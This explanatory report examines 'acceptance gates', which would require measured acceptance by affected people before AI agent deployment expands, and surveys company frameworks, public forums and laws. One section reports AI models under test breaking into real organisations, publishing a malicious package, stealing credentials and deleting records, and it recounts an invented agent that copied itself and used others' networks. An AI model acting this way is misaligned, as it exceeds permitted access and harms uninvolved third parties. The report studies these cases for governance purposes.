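# Acceptance by affected people as a condition for expanding AI agent deployment

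## What is an acceptance gate, and why propose one for AI agents?

An acceptance gate is a rule that bars an organisation from expanding the deployment of a technology until it has measured a stated level of acceptance among the people the technology affects. Here the technology is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and changes things in the world, with little human approval of each step. Developers already test what agents can do and how safely they do it. A gate would also require acceptance by the people agents affect, many of whom neither chose the agents nor use them.

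In a hypothetical case, a housing agency has 10,000 tenants, 1,000 of whom are behind on rent. It runs an AI agent that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and tenancy rules. The agency now wants to let the agent schedule repairs and start proceedings against tenants who are behind on rent.

The agency begins with capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and help an organisation decide whether to deploy it and with what safeguards. Evaluators might give the agent several hundred old repair requests and check that it sends a plumber to the leak and an electrician to the dead socket. They might give it rent accounts full of late transfers and disputed charges, and count how often it opens a case against somebody who owes nothing. They might try to persuade it to cancel a debt. Even if the agent passes every test and makes fewer mistakes than the staff, the agency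 still does not know whether the tenants are willing to let the agent start proceedings against them. Nobody has asked them, and a harder test would only provide more information about the agent.

### Acceptance and its neighbours

Affected people are those whose interests an agent's actions change, whether or not they use the agent. A tenant behind on rent who has never opened the agency's chat window is affected as soon as the agent can start a case against her. So are the owners of any computer system an agent accesses. *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents hacking into other companies, which had not agreed to any involvement.

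For an acceptance gate, acceptance means willingness to let something go ahead. It can be much weaker than approval. For example, a tenant can think a plan is bad and still be willing to live with it.

Neither usage figures nor national polls can substitute for evidence that tenants accept the agency's use of an AI agent. If 7,000 tenants put a question to the agent last year, that figure measures user adoption. Some may have used it because the phone line had closed, and a tenant who asks about bin collections has not agreed to automated arrears proceedings. National polls measure attitudes to AI in general. Shah cites research from King's College London in which 41% of the British public said they were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. These results matter to ministers but are of little use to the agency, because a tenant's view of AI in general may differ from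 their view of this particular use. For example, a tenant who fears AI may still welcome an agent that gets the boiler repaired quickly.

An acceptance gate consults the people a specific deployment would affect, rather than the public at large. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues for a broader kind of consultation: a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity, that would help slow the development of the most powerful systems. Such an assembly would speak for everyone about AI as a whole.

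Consent is stricter than acceptance. It means permission that an informed person or group gives voluntarily, while free to refuse. A tenant who owes two months' rent and has nowhere else to live may not be free to refuse her landlord. And if a majority accepts, the people who said no still have not consented. An agency that has passed an acceptance gate can therefore say that enough tenants were willing, but it should not say that the tenants consented.

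Legitimacy is harder to define, and much of the case for a gate depends on it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes it from alignment, which concerns how well a system performs, including whether it pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Legitimacy concerns what right somebody has to set and enforce the system's objectives, and whether the people living under the system accept that authority as justified. Abiri uses the word in its sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis.

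The main example is social media. Platforms gave vastly more people a means to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets seen. Meta responded by creating the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Abiri thinks such bodies can lend legitimacy to how a platform moderates speech, but don't address why the platform should hold that power at all. The example shows that a useful system can lack recognised authority. It is weaker evidence about well-aligned systems, because many critics complained of harm as well as unauthorised rule, and a platform that harms its users is not a clear example of a well-aligned system.

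People can also recognize a power as legitimate when it doesn't deserve it. Abiri reports a survey study in China in which the formal features of law alone, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate.

A gate measures acceptance, which is only indirect evidence of legitimacy. One tenant may agree that the agency has the right to chase unpaid rent but object to an AI agent doing it. Her neighbour may think the agency has no legitimate authority, yet not care whether a person or an AI agent books the plumber.

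### The mining precedent

The acceptance gate most closely resembles the "social licence to operate" in the extractive industries, which means a community's continuing, informal acceptance of a project, as distinct from legal permission. *The Social Licence to Operate* (Breakey, 2023) retells the usual story of the term's origin, which credits the mining executive James Cooney, who used it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. Cooney, who worked on managing risk for companies in developing countries, had noticed that local communities, sometimes with the help of international campaign groups, could disrupt a mine or make it ruinously expensive even when the company had obeyed the law and had government support.

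Cooney did not coin the phrase, and it remains unknown who did. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) traces it to a doctoral thesis from May 1996, a speech by a Shell director that June and an August 1996 newspaper report of remarks by the head of National Australia Bank. All three used it as if readers or listeners already knew it. In 1993, papers for an inquiry by the Royal Society of Arts in London used the shorter "licence to operate" with the same meaning. The inquiry's director, Mark Goyder, remembered hearing the idea a year earlier from a former BP executive, who told him it was current in the extractive industries.

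The term "social licence" reached AI through work on autonomous weapons and data centres. A chapter in Breakey's 2023 edited collection applies it to lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, two specialists at the World Economic Forum, described it in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* as informal public approval that an industry has to earn and no statute can grant. Their main subject was data centres, the large computing facilities on which AI runs. Applying the idea to agents takes a further step, because an agent has no site and no obvious set of neighbours.

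Vanclay would object to a gate because it requires measurement, and he regards social licence as a metaphor and "certainly not something that should be measured". His objection is a strong one against anyone who claims that a survey score captures a community's whole relationship with a project. But a gate can rest on a narrower claim, that a specified number of people gave a particular answer to a particular question. Vanclay also warns that an absence of protest does not show that a community has granted a licence. This is a reason to ask people directly, since 1,000 tenants in arrears may be silent because they are content, don't know about the plan, or fear drawing the landlord's attention.

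### The five parts of a gate

Definitions of social licence centred on acceptance leave several things open, as Breakey points out: whose acceptance counts, how widespread it must be, and what should follow when it collapses. A company can live with that vagueness and may even find it convenient. A rule cannot work with it. For the invented agency, a complete gate might read like this:

> The agent may not start arrears proceedings until an outside survey firm has asked the 1,000 tenants in arrears whether they accept this use of it, and 70 per cent of them have said yes. The agency's board must follow the result. The answer lapses after twelve months, or sooner if the agent gains a new power.

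The agency, the 70 per cent and the twelve months are all invented, but any real gate has to specify the same five things: the population asked, the question put, the threshold, who decides on the result, and when the answer expires.

The choice of population can determine the result. Suppose that every tenant in arrears refuses and every other tenant agrees. An agency that asks all 10,000 tenants will report 90 per cent acceptance, while one that asks only those in arrears will report none.

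Wording matters nearly as much. People may say yes to "Do you accept our using AI to improve our services?" when they would say no to "Do you accept that an AI agent may start proceedings against you for unpaid rent before a member of staff has looked at your case?" The agency could also ask about repairs and arrears in a single question, and get approval for both because quick repairs are popular.

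The threshold is the level of measured acceptance at which the gate opens. The agency has to choose it before the count, or it will be tempted to treat whatever figure comes back as enough. It also has to say what the threshold is a percentage of. If 300 of the 1,000 tenants reply and 210 say yes, acceptance is 70 per cent among those who replied but 21 per cent among all tenants.

Someone must then decide whether the gate is open or shut. A board that wants the savings from automation has a stake in the outcome, so a designer might give the decision to a tenants' body or a regulator instead. The clause that assigns this decision must also state whether a refusal binds the agency or only advises it, which is the most controversial question about gates.

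Acceptance has an expiry date because both the tenants and the agent change. Vanclay insists that social licence keeps changing and that no assessment at a single point in time can capture it. Tenants move in and out, and some learn from experience what the agent is like. Software updates sometimes change the agent overnight, so the system tenants accepted last spring may no longer exist.

### Two reasons for asking

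Cooney made a practical point in 1997 about business risk. Breakey describes how people have since come to treat social licence as something like a moral requirement, which a company ought to meet even if no one can make trouble for it. Both ideas now appear in arguments about AI.

The moral argument is that people should have a say in what others do to them. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, angrily accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". The principle needs some limits when applied to a housing agency. Tenants do not vote on which accounting software their landlord buys, and few people would object to that. The case for asking them about the agent is that it would start a process that could end in them losing their homes, and they cannot easily move to another landlord. Even then, a gate is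 only one way of giving them a say. Abiri proposes a legal remedy, with rules made in forums that people already recognise as theirs, reasons they can follow, and a credible review of decisions. If elected councillors set a public agency's arrears policy in an open vote, the agency could argue that its tenants have already had their say.

The practical argument is that people who feel ignored will block projects. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes report that opposition in the United States blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, though the estimate does not separate the two. Shah's British example, care.data, is closer to the housing agency's case. This well-intentioned plan to link patients' records from family doctors with hospital data failed because its promoters thought it so obviously good that they could push it through without engaging the public.

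AI executives have made the practical argument themselves. On 20 January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an audience at Davos that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI if the results did not improve health, education, public services and business (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI* quotes an earlier written passage in which he said AI needs real-world impact to have "societal permission". Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published a week before Davos, used the history of canals, railways and highways to argue that big building programmes advance only "when communities feel that the gains outweigh the costs". The company made five promises to the places that host its data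 centres, covering electricity prices, water, jobs, taxes and local training, but none commits it to staying away if the community says no.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used stronger language when he told a podcaster in August 2026 that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future," according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In the same interview, he regretted that the industry had explained AI's benefits badly and acknowledged that some public scepticism of rapid change is healthy, as Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he published with his colleague Greg Brockman on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The plan resembles a gate because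 it would require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But safeguards concern the system and its makers, not whether affected people accept it. The permission Nadella describes follows from good results, and Altman's regret was about poor explanation. An acceptance gate requires more of a company than either, because the company must ask affected people before it expands, and they may refuse.

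The practical argument also applies less well to agents than the executives' remarks might suggest. Neighbours can hold up a data centre because it needs land and permits, but tenants in arrears have no similar power over a piece of software. According to Breakey, one of the most common definitions of social licence gives special weight to stakeholders who can disrupt an operation or reduce its profits. An agency that cared only about disruption would consult the tenants' association and the local paper. It could leave out the 1,000 tenants in arrears with little risk, because they are short of money and unlikely to organise, even though the moral argument requires asking them first.

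## Do AI companies or laws already require the acceptance of affected people?

AI companies and laws almost never require the acceptance of affected people. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. None of the four makes a release conditional on acceptance by the people it will affect. AI companies have asked members of the public what they think of AI agents, but without promising to act on the answers. Of the legal rules that come closest to requiring acceptance, only the American rule on calls with AI-generated voices makes an affected person's agreement a condition, and each person agrees only for themselves.

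Organisations can involve affected people to different degrees. They can inform people that a system is in use, or consult them while remaining free to reject what they recommend. A rule can also require an organisation to get each person's consent before acting on that person, or let a group refuse a deployment on behalf of all its members, including those who would have said yes. An acceptance gate lets a group refuse if its result is binding, but is a form of consultation if the result only advises the board.

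### Company safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability, and a model that has it needs stronger safeguards.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee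 of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group can choose whether to ask outside experts for an opinion.

OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It deals with smaller harms in other ways. If the hypothetical housing agency's agent wrongly started proceedings against all 1,000 tenants in arrears, it would cause a scandal, but the harm would be far below that threshold.

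In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its framework. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical.

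The breach made Hugging Face an affected party. OpenAI responded sensibly by isolating its research systems more strictly, monitoring them more closely and requiring stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. But OpenAI alone still decides when it is safe to resume, although other firms would suffer some of the harm from a mistake. The company intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but its announcement does not include a vote for them on when to resume.

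Anthropic's first policy was firmer and committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, because it feared that if one developer paused alone, the least careful competitors would set the pace.

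The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on deployment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks. Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

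The people who bear the risks might well disagree with the company about whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic provides for outside review of its reasoning, but it picks reviewers for their expertise in testing AI for dangerous capabilities and their independence from the company. These reviewers can publish criticism but can't block a release. Being affected by a release does not give someone a role in the procedure.

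Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Once a model reaches one, the company may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, that judgement can take into account whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

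Google DeepMind's manipulation category comes closest to the concerns of people affected by an AI system. It covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Even in this category, the company assesses how much harm a model could do and does not separately consider whether people object to being its targets.

Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. If a model could substantially contribute to such a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework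 mentions ordinary people only once, when it lists "user feedback" among the sources Meta uses to identify new catastrophic risks. Meta doesn't use this feedback to decide whether to release a model.

The companies have a good defence for relying on safety tests, since a poll cannot reveal whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and a popular model may still be dangerous. Companies also hold models back on safety grounds. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026. An acceptance requirement would have to be added to these tests because it could not replace them.

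The frameworks also apply too early to help the tenants, because they mostly govern the release of a model, while the invented housing agency is deciding what an existing agent may do. OpenAI does reassess an existing model when a significant change in its deployment could take it past a capability threshold. Permission to open arrears cases matters a great deal to tenants, but it doesn't improve the model's abilities in biology or hacking. The developer may never learn that the agency has granted it. A gate for this kind of expansion would therefore probably have to bind the organisation that deploys the agent, though the developer could perhaps require one in its terms of use.

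### The 2025 forum on AI agents

Companies have consulted the public about agents more than their safety frameworks suggest. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants were representative samples of the public in India and the United States.

The forum used Deliberative Polling, which records the opinions of a sample of the public after they have learned about a question and discussed it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how participants received briefing material, talked in small groups online and put questions to experts. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the material for accuracy and balance, and some also sat on the expert panels. This outside involvement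 was a serious attempt to stop the sponsoring companies from steering the result.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. When they deliberated, they were open to riskier uses with the right safeguards, such as privacy protection or requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents adapted to their culture and wanted agents to ask about their preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

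The most useful finding for an acceptance gate is that people attached conditions to their acceptance. If they had been asked only a yes-or-no question about financial agents, some might have said no even though they would have accepted the agents with a safeguard. The housing agency could therefore ask its tenants about several versions of the arrears plan, including one in which a staff member reviews every case.

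But the forum consulted people mainly as users. According to Meta, its guiding questions were "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The first could include people whom agents act upon, but the second leaves them out. The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised on the forum, asks in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* what limits agents should have "when they act on behalf of users". Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, likewise spoke of agents that respond to the needs of "people who use them" in a statement published by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

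The difference affects how much the housing agency can learn from the answers. An approval step reassures users because they decide whether the agent acts. In the arrears case, the agency is the user, so a housing officer would give the approval. A tenant might still welcome that, since a person would at least have looked at her file, but the approval would be the landlord's and not hers. Similarly, someone might happily let an agent dispute a bill for them but object when a company's agent disputes their insurance claim. The participants' wish to know when they are dealing with an agent is more relevant to tenants, because knowing this protects a tenant who answers the phone as much as a customer who opens an app.

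Like national polls, the samples suit a company that designs a product for everybody, but they could not represent one landlord's tenants, let alone those behind on rent.

The consultation was careful, but a company could take part and then ignore every finding. Neither Meta's account nor Stanford's records a promise to change a product, delay a release or publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the participants' views showed the importance of the company's existing work on security, privacy and safeguards, and that she looked forward to strengthening industry standards. Meta called public consultation "an important step" towards understanding what people expect. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

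AI companies had run public-input exercises before. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 people help draft a constitution, a set of principles for an AI model to follow (Tech Policy Press, *Let the Public Govern AI*). Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Meta held a forum on chatbots with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders. In October 2024 Meta consulted roughly 1,000 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South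 Africa about agents. The questions again concerned users, including how agents should give them "proactive, personalized experiences" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Another Meta forum brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and revised parts of its published rules for them. Public input has therefore changed some of the principles that companies give their models, but no company agreed in advance to let it stop a release.

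### The nearest legal rules

The European Union comes closest to a general rule about affected people with Article 27 of its AI Act, which requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

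An organisation can complete all of this without speaking to any affected people. The Act's preamble suggests organisations could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organisations to involve those representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left that out. A separate article does require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

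The invented housing agency might have to carry out an assessment if it were in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits and services. It is debatable whether starting arrears proceedings in social housing counts. The duty to carry out an assessment was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone its rules for these high-risk uses to December 2027.

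US federal agencies' use of AI is governed by M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, and give people a way to appeal. They should also seek feedback from end users and the public, where appropriate, and use it in their decisions. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

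Under M-25-21, an agency that neglects the required practices is supposed to stop using the system unless it has a waiver. This requirement makes the memorandum stronger than a company forum. But once the agency has listened to the public, no level of opposition obliges it to stop. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced directed agencies to consult "affected communities", the people who matter most to an acceptance gate, whereas M-25-21 refers to end users and the public. Neither memorandum applies to a local landlord that runs its own system.

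American law requires individual consent in a much narrower area, telephone calls that use AI-generated voices. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them therefore need the prior express consent of the person called, except in emergencies and some other exempt cases, and marketing calls face stricter requirements. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. However, the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that judges in such lawsuits need not accept the commission's reading of the Act.

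This rule protects people who never chose the AI agent, but it also shows how little legal consent can require. The commission has long held that people who knowingly give out their phone number have agreed to receive calls on it, at least for purposes other than marketing. A tenant who wrote her number on a tenancy form years ago may therefore count as having consented to an AI-voiced call about her rent. She would not have consented in the fuller sense, which requires being informed and free to refuse.

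Even a properly informed refusal would achieve little in the arrears case. If 400 of the 1,000 tenants in arrears refuse AI-voiced calls, the agency must leave them off the agent's call list, but the agent can still start proceedings against them and send the notice by post. A caller can skip people who refuse, but a landlord can't realistically collect rent only from tenants who agree to its methods, so individual consent works much better for calls than for a policy that applies to every tenant.

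For a decision of that kind, people need a way to refuse as a group. Oakland, California, has a similar arrangement in which city departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. However, elected councillors decide, and the city does not measure residents' acceptance.

| Example | Whose views count | Force | What a refusal can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four companies' safety frameworks | Executives, with advice from experts | Informing, through published reports | Nothing |
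| 2025 forum on AI agents | 503 members of the public in two countries | Consulting | Nothing |
| Earlier public-input exercises | Samples of the public | Consulting | Nothing |
| EU fundamental-rights impact assessment | The organisation using the system | Informing; consulting is optional | Nothing |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | End users and the public, where appropriate | Consulting | Nothing, once the agency has listened |
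| US rule on AI-generated voices | Each person called | Requiring individual consent | AI-voiced calls to that person |
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | The elected city council | Allowing a group to refuse, through its representatives | City departments' use of the technology |

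## Who counts as affected by an AI agent?

An AI agent has no physical site, so an organisation has to work out whom to ask from what the agent does. A mining company, by contrast, can draw a line around the land it wants to dig, the river below it and the road its lorries will use, and most of the people it needs to ask live inside that line. Even when a project has a site, people argue about where the line should run. Canadians dispute which First Nations must consent to a nuclear waste site, and a Swiss canton overruled one of its villages about another such site.

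Identifying the people affected can be hard even for a small task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case set in 2030, in which a user taps "Yes" when an agent offers to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents, and together they speed up the connection by using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's, without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection. The article is about legal liability, but the case also shows why consultation is difficult. The user could not have asked the neighbours because the user did not know the agent would use their networks.

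Computer scientists have mostly studied an agent's relationship with its programmer or user. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, also deals with third parties. For example, it addresses whether a seller knows whom a buyer's agent represents, so that the seller can decide whether to do business. Their subject is online commerce, where a third party can usually refuse to deal with an agent. A tenant behind on rent can't refuse to deal with the housing agency's agent, even though she knows whom it represents.

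### What public documents show about third parties

People who write about agents often acknowledge effects on others, but they rarely explain how those others could object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public documents about systems that do more than produce text, including 46 research papers as well as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 documents, partly visible in 15 and unclear in 18. Only one document clearly included a way for somebody to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, and it was a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, not a description of a working agent.

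The documents gave much more detail about what agents do. Of these, 40 clearly showed which tools or outside systems the agent acted through, and 37 included a clear record of its actions. Such records help developers find faults, but may be no use to an outsider. In one of Shi and DiFranzo's examples, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger may have no access to the agent and no reference number to quote.

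The figure of 1 in 63 can't be read as a rate for products, because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with enough technical detail to inspect, and much of the sample consists of research papers, coding agents and English-language sources. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no completed check by a second. A company may also handle complaints through its terms of service or a support desk, which a paper on how well an agent edits code would be unlikely to mention. The other figure, 30 in 63, is more useful for designing an acceptance gate. Nearly half the documents made clear that the agent affected people other than its user, even though most were written about something else. An organisation that deploys such an agent can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing about those effects.

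### Bystanders who lose options

An agent can affect people who never appear in its records. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that reduce a bystander's control over her surroundings by helping a user. They call this bystander disempowerment, and an assistant can cause it without hostile intent. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

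A person's control can be measured by empowerment, the mutual information between their actions over the next few steps and the state of the world afterwards. Mutual information is how much an observer learns about one thing from knowing another. Suppose a bystander picks at random among four moves, and each leads to a different square. An observer who knows her move knows where she will end up, so her empowerment is two bits. If an obstacle makes all four moves end on the same square, her empowerment is zero.

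Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps less weight. They compare the total under a trained assistant with the total under a reference assistant, which in their experiments acts at random:

> disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

A positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered her. The calculation doesn't require the assistant to know what she wants, which helps because an agent rarely knows strangers' goals.

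The experiments used simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new goal on reaching it. The assistant was trained only to help the user. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The weakest could only push adjacent boxes, while the strongest could move any box from anywhere and freeze the bystander for three steps.

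The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. Both extremes came from the strongest assistant. The rate was 96% when it inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and 27% when it tried to increase the user's empowerment instead. The researchers suspect that in the first case it treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop them. For the two weakest kinds of assistant, the choice of objective made no significant difference. A list of an agent's abilities is therefore not enough to predict whom it will harm, because the same abilities can have very different effects under different objectives.

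Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed that square. Something similar could happen with the housing agency's repairs. The agency has a limited number of plumbers, and if the agent gives the early appointments to tenants who report faults in the chat window, a tenant who phones will wait longer. The agent may never have opened her file, in which case a list of affected people compiled from its records would leave her out.

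The percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents harm bystanders. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that grids may not reflect real settings, and their simulated people never adapt, whereas a real tenant can complain or ring again. They also compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, not with having no assistant. In the condition with freezing, the random assistant presumably freezes the bystander from time to time, which makes the trained one look better. The finding that carries over best is that an agent can serve its user well while leaving someone else with fewer options, and that a test of how well it serves the user won't detect this.

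In a preliminary trial of a remedy, the researchers trained the assistant to increase the empowerment of both people. Among the 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the others, but the user did worse. The remedy also requires a designer to know who the bystanders are and what each of them can do.

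### The companies nobody could have listed

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which models under test affected unconnected organisations. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

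In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further into its systems. The model had no prior information about this company. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

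A tester could have found the company with the matching name by searching for the name online. No such check would have identified the security company, because it became affected only when its scanner happened to download the package. People connected to the companies could also be affected. Anthropic later reported that the model in the matching-name case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

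An organisation can't count on affected people to come forward, either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Other developers had similar accidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports one at Meta, and according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's model guessed its way into three websites that it treated as part of its test.

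An agent that books plumbers is much less likely to do this. Anthropic had told its models to break into something and ran them without the usual safeguards, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents also happened during testing, so a condition on expanding deployment would not have applied to them. But they show that it can be impossible, even for a careful organisation, to list everyone affected.

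### All affected, or only those subject to the decision?

Political philosophers have long argued about who should have a say in a decision. A group can't decide this by voting, because it would first need to know who could vote. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), arguing that shared territory or nationality matters mainly because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests, so the right to vote should depend on those interests directly.

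Goodin also saw a circularity in the principle, since whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. To avoid it, he counted everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and he concluded that nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything. Critics take that conclusion as a reason to abandon the principle. Goodin accepted the conclusion and suggested limiting what a group has the power to decide where so wide a vote is impractical.

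The hypothetical housing agency has the same circular problem, because it has to choose whom to ask before it knows which version of the plan it will adopt. If the AI agent may start proceedings only after three missed payments, the plan mainly affects the 1,000 tenants already in arrears. If it may start them the day a payment is late, the plan affects anyone whose wages might come late, which could be most of the 10,000.

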